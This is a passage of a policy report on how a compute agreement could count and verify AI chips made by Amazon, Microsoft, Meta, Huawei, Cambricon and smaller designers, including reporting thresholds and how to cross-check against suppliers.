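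In July Amazon (2026) reported that its chips business had passed $25 billion in annualized revenue. That business includes Graviton, its general-purpose processor, so the figure doesn't help count Trainium chips. The October figure of one chip every 14 seconds comes from Jassy's call with investors, as reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). That rate is about 2.25 million chips a year, only 7% more than the annual total in April's release. Yet Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Newer chips that cost more and do more could explain much of the gap, as could spending on buildings or a difference between "landed" and "installed". A count that mixes all models can stay almost level while computing power rises steeply.

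Other outlets blurred the wording further. Constellation Research's *AWS growth accelerates to 28% in Q1* described the 2.1 million chips that had "landed" as "deployed". Kaohoon International's *Amazon Posts Robust 1Q26 Earnings from AWS Growth and Surging AI Investment* (2026) described them both as production and as units delivered. Production, delivery and deployment can be months apart, so a treaty body that collected its numbers from the press would mix three different counts.

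A declaration would have to leave no room for this. Amazon should report an exact number of packages for each model, as of a date that is the same for every company, such as the last day of the quarter. It should also account for every package it has ever received:

received = running + installed but idle + in storage + scrapped + passed to someone else.

If the two sides do not match, the agency can ask why before it sends anyone to a data center. The scrapped category will matter more as chips age, because a running total like Amazon's 1.4 million never goes down. Amazon should then break down the first three categories by building, which it has not done publicly for all its chips.

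### Trainium3 and the older chips

The February count covered only Trainium2. Amazon had made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025 and said in its February release that the chip was already handling customers' work, but gave no number. The starting date is also unclear, since Jassy said in April that Trainium3 had "just started shipping at the start of 2026" (Amazon, 2026). The only public figure for early volumes is Morgan Stanley's forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025. That forecast was a year old by then, and it counted chips at the packaging stage, before delivery. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its model and acknowledged that its total for Amazon might therefore be too low.

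The omission gets more serious every quarter. Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all its Trainium3 supply by mid-2026, and Trainium4 is due in 2027. The contracts behind this demand are mostly stated in gigawatts, which are hard to convert into chip counts, as in AMD's and Google's deals. Anthropic will get up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and OpenAI will get about two, starting in 2027.

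Outside estimates for the chips before Trainium2 differ by a factor of five. A SemiAnalysis chart implies that Amazon produced about 200,000 Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024, around 14% of its Trainium2 total for 2024 and 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Subtracting 300,000 Trainium2 chips leaves a million older ones. But Omdia may have counted more of the 1.3 million as Trainium2, and Epoch AI does not know how Omdia divided them.

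The disagreement is fairly small in terms of computing power. The older chips are about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, so a million of them would equal some 200,000 H100s, and 200,000 of them would equal 40,000. Epoch AI reasonably treats this as a minor uncertainty. It would be a bigger problem for a chip registry, because inspectors would not know whether they had 800,000 more chips to find. About 80 of the older chips would reach 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold at which the draft superintelligence treaty requires a state to register a cluster. Amazon could settle the question from its inventory.

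### One company's records

Amazon is in some ways the ideal reporting point, because a compute agreement could get a designer's report and an owner's report from the same company, with no resellers in between. But no buyer has a matching record. When Nvidia sells a chip to Microsoft, each company has its own records, so a false declaration by one would conflict with the other's. Suppose Amazon received 1.5 million Trainium2 chips and declared 1.4 million. At SemiAnalysis' estimate of $4,000 each, the undeclared 100,000 would cost $400 million, or about 0.3% of Amazon's capital spending in 2025. Financial auditors would have no reason to notice, although the chips would match the computing power of 67,000 H100s.

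A partial second record may be developing inside Amazon. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes a reorganization in December 2025 that moved Annapurna into a division outside AWS, with its own profit-and-loss account. If Annapurna now charges AWS for chips, both should have a record of the transfer. Comparing the two records would catch clerical errors but do little against deliberate concealment, because both belong to Amazon.

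Anthropic uses more than a million Trainium chips, so it is better placed than most outsiders to check Amazon's count. Its bills and engineering logs could confirm a large part of the total, but they don't cover chips that Anthropic doesn't use. Anthropic is also not a neutral source, because Amazon owns a stake in it. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating gains, mainly on that investment.

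The suppliers are more useful because TSMC and the memory makers know what went into the chips, and server manufacturers handle them just before delivery. Amazon (2026) announced in September that the manufacturer Wiwynn would expand a plant in Texas that makes custom hardware for its data centers. If this includes Trainium servers, inspectors could get a count that Amazon does not control from Wiwynn's shipping records in the United States, avoiding the diplomatic difficulty of demanding records from Taiwan. An agreement should therefore accept Amazon's declaration only if at least one supplier submits a matching one. Inspectors could check the locations Amazon declares by making surprise visits to a random sample of its buildings, including those it lists as having no AI chips.

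### Trainium in other companies' buildings

Amazon plans to stop being Trainium's only owner, as Google has already done with the TPU. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip and AI model work, said the company was in talks to sell Trainium for use in other companies' data centers, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026). He would not name the potential customers but mentioned growing demand outside the United States for computing power under local control. Jassy confirmed the plan on the October earnings call. Shipments should begin in late 2027, at first as complete systems, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

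As of early December 2026, Amazon is not yet selling Trainium, but some of the chips already seem to be in data centers it does not operate. TechSpot reports that Amazon's engineers are testing them in data centers "not built by AWS", which could include buildings that Amazon rents and operates itself. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026), however, describes trials in data centers that Amazon does not operate. The number of chips is probably small, but a declaration would still need to list them, with the address of the test site and the name of its operator.

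In its February 2026 release, Amazon introduced AWS AI Factories, which turn a customer's existing data center into an AI facility. If Amazon still owns the equipment, its inventory will cover those chips, but inspectors will need the customer's permission to enter the building.

Sales will create invoices, which the program has lacked. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000, so $1 billion in sales would mean 40,000 to 50,000 chips, or somewhat fewer if Amazon sells complete systems that include other equipment. An outsider could estimate chip numbers this way only for the chips Amazon sells, and only if Amazon reports those sales separately from rental income and from Graviton, which it may also start selling. Chips at buyers' sites will be harder to track than those at Amazon's own. A foreign customer that wants Trainium for local control may not want Amazon to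 keep reporting where the chips are. The sales contract is the easiest place to settle this. Shipments are about a year away, so governments have time to require a clause that makes each buyer report its chips, and any resale, to a national authority.

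## Microsoft, Meta and the growing number of custom chips

Amazon has published at least one count of its Trainium chips. Microsoft has given no comparable figure for Maia, its in-house AI chip, and Meta has given only an order of magnitude for its Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) chips. Epoch AI's sales data includes neither Maia nor MTIA. Both programs have been small so far, but Microsoft and Meta plan to deploy many more of their own chips from 2027. OpenAI now has a chip too, as do about half a dozen startups, so a compute agreement would have to settle which of these companies must report.

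### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft uses its Maia chips for inference. It introduced the current one, Maia 200, in January 2026 and already uses it in production (Deutscher 2026, *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*). Maia 200 runs the Copilot assistant and supports Microsoft's model-building team. Microsoft planned to move the coding tool GitHub Copilot onto it by the end of the year (Peddie 2026, *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*). In May, Anthropic was in talks to rent servers with Maia 200 chips, according to *ASIC商业化，拐点已至*, a Chinese trade article TMTPost published in June 2026. But Microsoft named no outside customer when it announced the next generation in October.

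Judging by the chip's reported speed, Microsoft would need only about 80,000 Maia 200s to equal 1% of the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025. TMTPost gives the chip's peak speed as more than 10 petaflops (10,000 trillion operations per second) with 4-bit numbers. Chips usually run about half as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would mean about 5 petaflops, or some 2.5 times the speed of an H100 (about 2 petaflops). Microsoft has published nothing that shows whether it has installed 20,000 Maia 200s or 200,000.

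The next chip, Maia 300, should reach data centers in 2027. Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) presents the plan as partly a way to save money. Microsoft describes the rollout as "multi-gigawatt" and wants Maia to become its main source of inference capacity over time. Peddie reports that a rack of 96 chips draws up to 167 kilowatts, or 1.74 kilowatts per chip with its share of the rack's other equipment. One gigawatt of racks would therefore hold

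1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.74 kW ≈ 575,000 chips.

"Multi-gigawatt" could mean two gigawatts, enough for over a million chips, or four, enough for 2.3 million. Both counts would be lower if the figure includes power for cooling the building. Microsoft has not said what share of its AI work will run on Maia.

Maia 300 is also a good test of the definitions in a reporting form. Deutscher describes four computing dies, a control die and two more that move data in and out, with eight stacks of memory around them. Microsoft would count this as one package, while a factory might count four dies or all seven.

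Converting Maia 300 to H100-equivalents would hide much of its improvement over Maia 200. Microsoft says a full rack produces up to seven times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models generate). The new rack holds twice as many chips, so each chip produces up to about 3.5 times as many. But a chip's peak computing power rises by at most 36%, according to Peddie, who attributes much of the gain in token output to faster memory. An agreement that limited H100-equivalents would count Maia 300 as a modest upgrade, even though it might serve more than three times as many users. Microsoft should therefore declare each chip model's memory capacity and bandwidth along with its peak speed.

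### Meta's MTIA

Meta built MTIA to run the ranking and recommendation models behind its ads and feeds (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining MTIA*). *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes the later MTIA 300 chip as Meta's first for training, though still for ranking and recommendation models.

In March 2026 Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips. Epoch AI thinks most of them are the older MTIA 100 and 200, which have a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If that fraction is a tenth, 200,000 to 900,000 chips would equal 20,000 to 90,000 H100s. That is well under 1% of the world's stock of AI computing power, so a registry that omitted MTIA in 2025 would have missed very little of it.

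That could change quickly, because Meta has several newer chips on the way. *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (The News International, 2026) cites an internal memo, seen by Reuters, that scheduled production of a chip called Iris for September 2026, after six weeks of testing without major problems. Broadcom worked on the design, and TSMC is the manufacturer. *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same plan. Two more chips, Arke (also called MTIA 450) and Astrid, should follow in 2027 (The News International, *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027*, 2026). The 14-gigawatt target covers all of Meta's computing, including the Nvidia and AMD chips it will keep buying, so it can't be used to count MTIA chips.

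Press coverage of these chips is inconsistent. The July article presents Iris as the first AI chip Meta has had made, although Meta had reported four months earlier that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of such chips. The article also calls Iris the fourth generation, while the September article, from the same outlet, calls the later chip Arke the third. Meta would have to report chips by agreed model names, because people could easily disagree in good faith about which chips belong to "generation three".

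### The $987 million that Meta paid Broadcom

Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. It had to disclose the figure because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board, according to a note by Epoch AI. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose large dealings with businesses in which their directors have an interest, so that shareholders can check for favoritism. The rule applies only while the two companies share a director, so the figure could disappear from Meta's filings even as its orders grew.

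The figure helped Epoch AI estimate Google's orders, but it is much less useful for counting Meta's own chips. There is no public price for an MTIA chip, so an outsider would have to borrow one. Epoch AI's median prices for Google's TPUs, which Broadcom also supplies, run from $2,300 for an old inference chip to $12,000 for the v7. If Meta had spent the whole sum on chips in that range, it would have received between

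$987 million ÷ $12,000 ≈ 82,000 and $987 million ÷ $2,300 ≈ 429,000.

But Broadcom also sells networking equipment, and Epoch AI warns that some of the money may have gone to things other than chips. If half of it did, the lower figure falls to 41,000, a tenth of the higher one. Some of the payments may also have been for design work on chips that arrived later. The disclosure is good evidence that Meta had a substantial chip program in 2024, and an inspector could use it to decide whom to ask for numbers.

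### The newer programs in late 2026

On June 24, 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom presented Jalapeño, an inference chip. According to TMTPost, OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into silicon, TSMC makes the chip, and Celestica builds the boards and racks. OpenAI already had samples. It planned a small first deployment for the end of 2026, full volume production in the first half of 2028, and up to 10 gigawatts in the long term.

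Several startups already sell chips. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) covers Cerebras, which went public this year, along with d-Matrix, the Dutch company Axelera AI and the South Korean company FuriosaAI. Martin gives a volume only for FuriosaAI, which plans to produce 20,000 cards in 2026.

| Program | Status in late 2026 | Public figure for volume |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Maia 200 | In use | None |
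| Meta MTIA 100, 200 and 300 | In use | "Hundreds of thousands" by March 2026 |
| Cerebras WSE-3T | On sale | None |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | In production | 20,000 cards planned for 2026 |
| d-Matrix Corsair | Increasing production since June | None |
| Axelera Europa | On sale | None |
| Meta Iris | Production planned for September 2026 | None |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Samples; small deployment planned for end of 2026 | Up to 10 gigawatts in the long term |
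| Microsoft Maia 300 | Deployment planned for 2027 | "Multi-gigawatt" |
| Meta Arke and Astrid | Deployment planned for 2027 | None |

Tesla is harder to place in such a list. It designs the AI chips in its cars, and in July 2025 Elon Musk announced that Samsung would make a later chip, AI6, in Texas. Musk has suggested that Tesla could also put such chips in data centers. If it did, a rule that exempted car chips would also exempt the same chips on server boards, so the exemption should depend on where Tesla installs them. Musk's AI company, xAI, built its large clusters with Nvidia GPUs, which Nvidia would report.

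An announcement is poor evidence that chips exist. In late 2024 Intel forecast selling 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025. Each is roughly equal to an H100 on paper, so these sales would have amounted to about 1% of the world's stock. But by mid-2025 Intel had written off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory, and Epoch AI doubts that it met the forecast. The write-off reduced the inventory's value in Intel's accounts, but any finished chips in it would still work. An agreement should require designers to declare written-off chips until they can show that they have scrapped them.

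Chip programs also end or change owners. Meta bought the chip startup Rivos for more than $2 billion in September 2025, and within months the two teams were fighting over pay and over whose technology to use. TMTPost cites reports that Meta has in effect canceled the Rivos project. Nvidia largely absorbed Groq, which had told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, in a deal that Epoch AI calls a quasi-acquisition. A registry would still need someone to be responsible for the chips Groq had already sold. The simplest rule would pass that duty to whoever takes over the design or, if no one does, to the last owner of the company's records.

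### How much computing power each reporter adds

In early 2024, Cheng wrote that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. Epoch AI more recently estimated that Nvidia has just over 60% of total AI computing power. The figures differ mostly because they measure different things. Cheng left out most companies that kept their chips for themselves, while Epoch AI includes Google's and Amazon's chips.

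The older claim still holds for merchant chips, which are sold mainly to other companies. Epoch AI's quarterly table from January 2026 lists shipments by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei are the three merchant sellers, and Nvidia and AMD account for 95% of the trio's combined computing power. A registry limited to merchant chips could still work with two American companies, but it would leave out Google's and Amazon's chips, which provide more than a fifth of the computing power in the table.

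Across the whole table, Nvidia's share is 63%, Google's 17%, Amazon's 10%, AMD's 6% and Huawei's 4%. But the table includes an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon's own count later showed to be too high. With 1.4 million instead, Amazon's share falls to between 6% and 7% and Nvidia's rises to 66%. Nvidia's true share is probably a little higher, since its figures stop in October 2025 while Amazon's and Huawei's run to the end of the year.

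Epoch AI believes that the designers it does not track probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It calls its research on most of them fairly shallow, so the last column of this table uses 10% as a cautious figure.

| Who reports | Number of companies | Share of tracked computing power | Share of all, if a tenth is untracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | 2 | 71% | 64% |
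| Those two and Google | 3 | 89% | 80% |
| Those three and Amazon | 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Those four and Huawei | 5 | 100% | 90% |
| Those five, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and at least six smaller designers | 14 or more | 100% | Close to 100% |

Adding Google raises coverage the most, by 16 percentage points in the last column, and Amazon adds another six. Covering the final 10 points would require at least nine more companies, several of which would add far less than one point each. FuriosaAI's entire planned output for 2026, for example, would round to 0%.

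One percent is still a lot of computing power. The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and

1% × 20.2 million = 202,000.

That is enough for 20 sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection unreliable below roughly that size. The total is also more than 12,000 times the size at which the draft superintelligence treaty would require a cluster to be registered. If a tenth of the world's computing power is missing from Epoch AI's data, the missing part amounts to more than two million H100-equivalents.

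The same arithmetic is a reason to get the largest declarations right before pursuing the smallest designers. Nvidia accounts for two-thirds of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 13 million, so an error of only 1.5% in its count would also hide about 200,000. An agency with a small staff would gain more from checking Nvidia's count against figures from its packaging plants than from collecting forms from a dozen startups.

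### Why coverage could fall quickly

These percentages describe chips that already exist, but Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the chips that exist at the start of a year make up only 30% of the total at its end. A new designer could go from nothing to several percent of the world's computing power in two years. In one year, 1% of the total would grow from 202,000 H100-equivalents to about 670,000.

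DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that 26 million of these chips will ship in 2027. Custom chips would make up 15.3 million of them, outnumbering GPUs for the first time. Even if Nvidia and AMD made all of the remaining 10.7 million, they would account for 41% of shipments, down from the 54% that the forecast's growth rates imply for 2026. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to have 35.1% of shipments and Google 30.9%.

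Another 7.3 million custom chips, or 28% of the total, would come from Amazon and everyone else. Amazon probably accounts for a large part of them, but Meta could too. Chip industry sources cited in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) expect Meta's purchases of cloud AI chips to catch up soon with Google's or Amazon's.

The forecast counts units, so it understates Nvidia's share of computing power. Many custom chips, such as the older MTIA models, are cheaper and slower than a Blackwell. The forecast also comes from a single firm, and shortages of memory or packaging materials could make it wrong. But the trend toward custom chips is hard to dispute when Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all announced expansions. An agreement that named only Nvidia and AMD as its reporting points would cover a smaller share of the world's new computing power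 each year, even if both companies complied fully.

### Could design-service firms report instead?

A few firms help develop many of the custom chips. Broadcom works on Google's TPU, Meta's MTIA and OpenAI's Jalapeño. Marvell and Alchip help Amazon with Trainium. MediaTek is joining the TPU program and also works with Meta, according to Liu's sources. Global Unichip (GUC), a Taiwanese firm whose largest shareholder is TSMC, does similar work for other companies. An agency might reasonably ask these five firms for their figures instead of asking the growing number of designers they work for.

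Having Broadcom, Marvell and Alchip report in place of Google and Amazon would save no effort for now. Together, the three companies cover Google and Amazon, which account for about 24% of the computing power in Epoch AI's corrected table. Nvidia and AMD would still have to report for themselves, so 96% coverage would require reports from five companies, compared with four if the designers all reported directly.

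The advantage would grow with the number of programs. Tan has spoken of six core customers for Broadcom's AI chips. If Broadcom reported every package by model and customer, an agency would get six programs' numbers from one company, already in the same units. Broadcom's figures would also cover a new customer from the day its first chips arrived, when the customer might not yet know it had to report.

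But five design-service firms would miss a good deal:

- **Companies that do their own physical design.** Nvidia is the main one. Any designer can join it by hiring enough engineers, after which its chips would drop out of a design-service firm's reports.
- **Microsoft's Maia, possibly.** Peddie names TSMC as the manufacturer of Maia 300 but no design partner. If Microsoft has one, inspectors would first have to find out who it is.
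- **Startups and others that order in their own names.** If a startup ordered its chips directly from TSMC, or Tesla from Samsung, no design-service firm would have a sale to report.
- **Orders that bypass the usual partner.** TMTPost reports that Google has ordered more than three million TPUs from Intel. If Google placed that order itself, Broadcom may have no record of it. At the TPU v7's computing power, three million chips would equal about seven million H100s, a third of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

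A design-service firm may also not know how many chips are made. Broadcom buys finished TPUs and resells them, so it knows how many it handles. But a firm that Amazon pays only to help with a layout might never see the factory order. SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, reports that Marvell and Alchip get a much smaller share of the profit on Amazon's chips than Broadcom gets on its custom chips. That could reflect a narrower role, or just hard bargaining by Amazon.

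When a chip family is split among several partners, each partner also has only a partial total. According to Liu's sources, Qualcomm and Arm are involved in Meta's chips along with Broadcom and MediaTek, but neither Qualcomm nor Arm is on the list of five. Only Meta could be sure of having the complete number. Three of the five firms (MediaTek, Alchip and GUC) are Taiwanese, so an agreement between governments would face the same obstacle with them as with TSMC.

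Design-service firms are therefore better as a second source than as a replacement. If the owner of the architecture reports each chip, as the TPU case suggests it should, an agency can check six designers' reports against Broadcom's list. The firms could also give early warning of new programs. TMTPost reports that OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, and that full volume production will come about two years after the first samples. If the firms had to notify the agency at tape-out, it would have plenty of time to add a program to its own list before full production.

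### Where to set the threshold

An agreement could exempt small designers by requiring reports only from those above a certain output. For example, if each of FuriosaAI's 20,000 cards has a quarter of an H100's computing power, the company's production this year equals 5,000 H100s, or 0.025% of the world's stock. A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents a year would exempt it in 2026. But the company expects to more than double production, which would put it above that threshold.

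The production that goes unreported because of a threshold can be no larger than the threshold multiplied by the number of designers below it. With a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents a year, 20 designers just under it could together produce 200,000, or 1% of the 2025 stock. There are probably fewer than 20 such companies today. With a threshold of 1,000, it would take 200 designers to reach the same total, which is very unlikely. A threshold of 100,000 would be too high, because two companies could together reach 1% and Microsoft might be exempt in some years.

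Counting chips would be simpler than counting H100-equivalents, but it would not account for differences in chip size. Cerebras makes each of its chips from most of a silicon wafer, which could otherwise hold around 60 large GPU dies, so a thousand Cerebras chips use about as much silicon as 60,000 of those dies. A threshold of 5,000 chips might exempt Cerebras but include a company that made small inference cards.

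The threshold should also apply to cumulative output. A designer that made 9,000 H100-equivalents every year would never cross an annual threshold of 10,000, but would have made 45,000 after five years. Related companies should count as one, so that a designer can't avoid the threshold by splitting its output among subsidiaries.

Filling in the form would take a small designer very little effort. FuriosaAI must already know how many cards it has had made, and listing them by model might take an afternoon. Confidentiality is a more serious problem. An outsider could learn little about any single buyer from Nvidia's total, but a startup with two large customers could expose their orders by declaring its sales. FuriosaAI's customers include LG and Samsung's IT services arm, and a rival that learned its quarterly shipments could make a good guess at what each had bought. An agency could prevent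 this by publishing only a combined total for all designers below some size.

A two-part reporting duty would work better than a full exemption for small designers. Every designer would register a new chip at tape-out, giving its specifications, its foundry and the number it plans to make. Only designers above the threshold would also file quarterly counts of packages and first buyers. FuriosaAI's filings so far would have come to one page. Before production began, Microsoft would have had to report how many Maia 300 chips it planned to make. The only public indication of that number is the word "multi-gigawatt".

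## Chinese designers, and orders placed under another company's name

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, accounts for about 4% of the computing power that outsiders track. A compute agreement between the United States and China would still have to cover Huawei, because neither government would limit its own companies while the other's went uncounted.

### Huawei and its Chinese competitors

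Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to data from the research firm IDC reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

| Designer | Shipped in China in 2025 (IDC) | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend) | 812,000 | Ascend 950 in use, 960 due in 2027 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 265,000 | Increasing production |
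| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | About 116,000 | Increasing production |
| Cambricon | About 116,000 | Aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026 |
| ByteDance | Not listed | Developing its own chips |

The first four companies shipped 79% of the cards. Three smaller ones (Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX) bring the total to about 91%, so China would need only a handful of reporting companies. Alibaba's chips would be among the harder ones to check, because chips that stay in the company may leave no sales record, as with Amazon's Trainium. An analyst quoted in Invest in China's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* credits T-Head's high shipments partly to Alibaba's own demand.

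IDC's total also depends on what counts as an AI chip. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators in 2026, up 136% from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure, so DIGITIMES probably leaves out many of the cards that IDC includes.

The two main versions of Huawei's current family are the Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production early in 2026, and the 950DT, which has faster memory and was due in the fourth quarter. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is about half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

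Huawei's figures are hard to convert into chip counts. In September its rotating chairman, David Wang, said the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many chips, to more than 370 customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that he did not say how many chips a supernode holds. Huawei's 2025 system links 384 chips and its newest links up to 8,192, so 1,000 supernodes would contain 384,000 chips if all were the older system and up to 8.2 million if all were the newest. The higher figure is far more than Huawei could have made.

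### From 200,000 chips to 805,000

On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told a House committee that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (quoted in full in the Indian magazine *Swarajya*). Three months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), put the year's output at 805,000 and called Kessler's figure "significantly off the mark". The investment firm Bernstein estimated 700,000.

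The last column of this table uses Epoch AI's ratios of about 0.35 H100s for an older 910B and about 0.77 for a 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | Up to 200,000 | At most 150,000 |

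The SemiAnalysis total is 15% higher than Bernstein's in number of chips but more than 40% higher in computing power, because Bernstein expected a larger share of the chips to be the older model.

The gap between these two and the Commerce Department's figure is too large for the mix of models to explain. One likely reason is that Kessler was talking about capacity. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) treats the 200,000 as the total Huawei could make. But Huawei could ship more chips than Chinese factories produced, because it had a stockpile of dies from TSMC. Epoch AI suggests that the 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

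The quantities are consistent with that. A 910C contains two computing dies and a 910B contains one, so the SemiAnalysis total would have required

(653,000 × 2) + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies.

If 200,000 of the 910Cs had Chinese dies, those chips used 400,000 dies, and Huawei needed about 1.06 million more. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, which would have been more than enough even after Huawei used some for its 2024 production.

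But the explanation does not fit all of the evidence. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory was limiting Huawei's production. If the Commerce Department had counted only chips with both Chinese dies and Chinese memory, its count should have been close to zero, because China's main memory maker, CXMT, had shipped very little high-bandwidth memory. Either the department thought SMIC was much less productive than SemiAnalysis did, or it used an unpublished definition.

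Revenue gives a rough check on the number of chips sold. Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Dividing by the two counts gives

$7.5 billion ÷ 200,000 = $37,500 and $7.5 billion ÷ 805,000 ≈ $9,300.

The first price is well above what Nvidia charged for an H100, a faster chip. The second is close to the roughly $8,500 Cambricon charged for its main chip. Some of the revenue may have come from servers and other equipment, but Huawei almost certainly sold far more than 200,000 chips. The calculation cannot show who made the dies.

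US officials later used a much higher estimate. A December 2025 letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a news report about the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. According to that report, the decision took into account an estimate that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Kessler had used the low figure to answer lawmakers who feared that China was catching up, while the high figure supported selling China more American chips. The two estimates are for different years, but China would have good reason to reject either as the starting point for a treaty.

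In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make a million chips in 2026 without more foreign memory, but Epoch AI now estimates that year's output at 1.5 million, half of them 950PRs. Huawei seems to have designed the 950PR around a slower, more available kind of memory, so an inspector who estimated Huawei's output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory would miss half the chips.

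An inspector could also wrongly conclude that two figures agree when one counts dies and the other counts chips. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 million chips, but all the models it includes have two computing dies, so they would need 3 million dies, almost twice as many as in the reported plan.

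### What Cambricon's annual report leaves out

Cambricon, a Beijing designer listed in Shanghai, produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436 in 2025, according to its annual report. The other 10,237 units went into stock. Huawei does not publish this kind of count, and neither Nvidia nor AMD regularly publishes both numbers.

The totals cover all of Cambricon's products, including small chips for devices outside data centers, which the company calls edge chips. Epoch AI uses revenue to separate these from the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main data center chip. It estimates that edge chips sold for about 471 yuan each in 2024 and assumes the same price for 2025, when they brought in 3.39 million yuan:

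3,390,000 ÷ 471 ≈ 7,200 edge chips.

That leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, which have roughly the computing power of 29,000 H100s. Edge chips were only 6% of units sold, so even a large error in their price would hardly change the result.

The missing breakdown could matter much more for 2026. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Epoch AI, Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 units, of which up to 300,000 would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. If the rest are weaker chips, the total number of units will be a poor guide to their combined computing power.

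A yearly count also goes out of date quickly. Cambricon's production grew fivefold in 2025, so anyone still using the 2024 figure at the end of 2025 would have missed 80% of current production. The total also doesn't show who has the chips. One customer accounted for 79.1% of Cambricon's revenue in 2024. Analysts widely believe it was ByteDance, which is consistent with a separate estimate that ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year. For a compute agreement, Cambricon would have to break its count down by model, first buyer and quarter, and SMIC, which makes the chips, would have to supply a matching count.

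### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

According to Asia Times, the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see who made them, reported on October 9, 2024, that an Ascend 910B from a Huawei training card contained a die made by TSMC. US export controls barred Huawei from buying the die.

TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Two people told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered chips matching one found in a Huawei processor (*TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*, The Jakarta Post, 2024). On October 27 Sophgo said that it had complied with all laws and had never had a business relationship with Huawei. According to The Edge Malaysia, it also said it had provided a detailed investigation report. Reuters could not determine how the chip had reached Huawei.

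Later accounts are more definite. Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which it calls a shell company. The House Select Committee on China puts the quantity at nearly three million chips, close to the SemiAnalysis figure of more than 2.9 million dies. Sophgo's denial contradicts these accounts of its role, but TechInsights' finding does not depend on what role Sophgo played.

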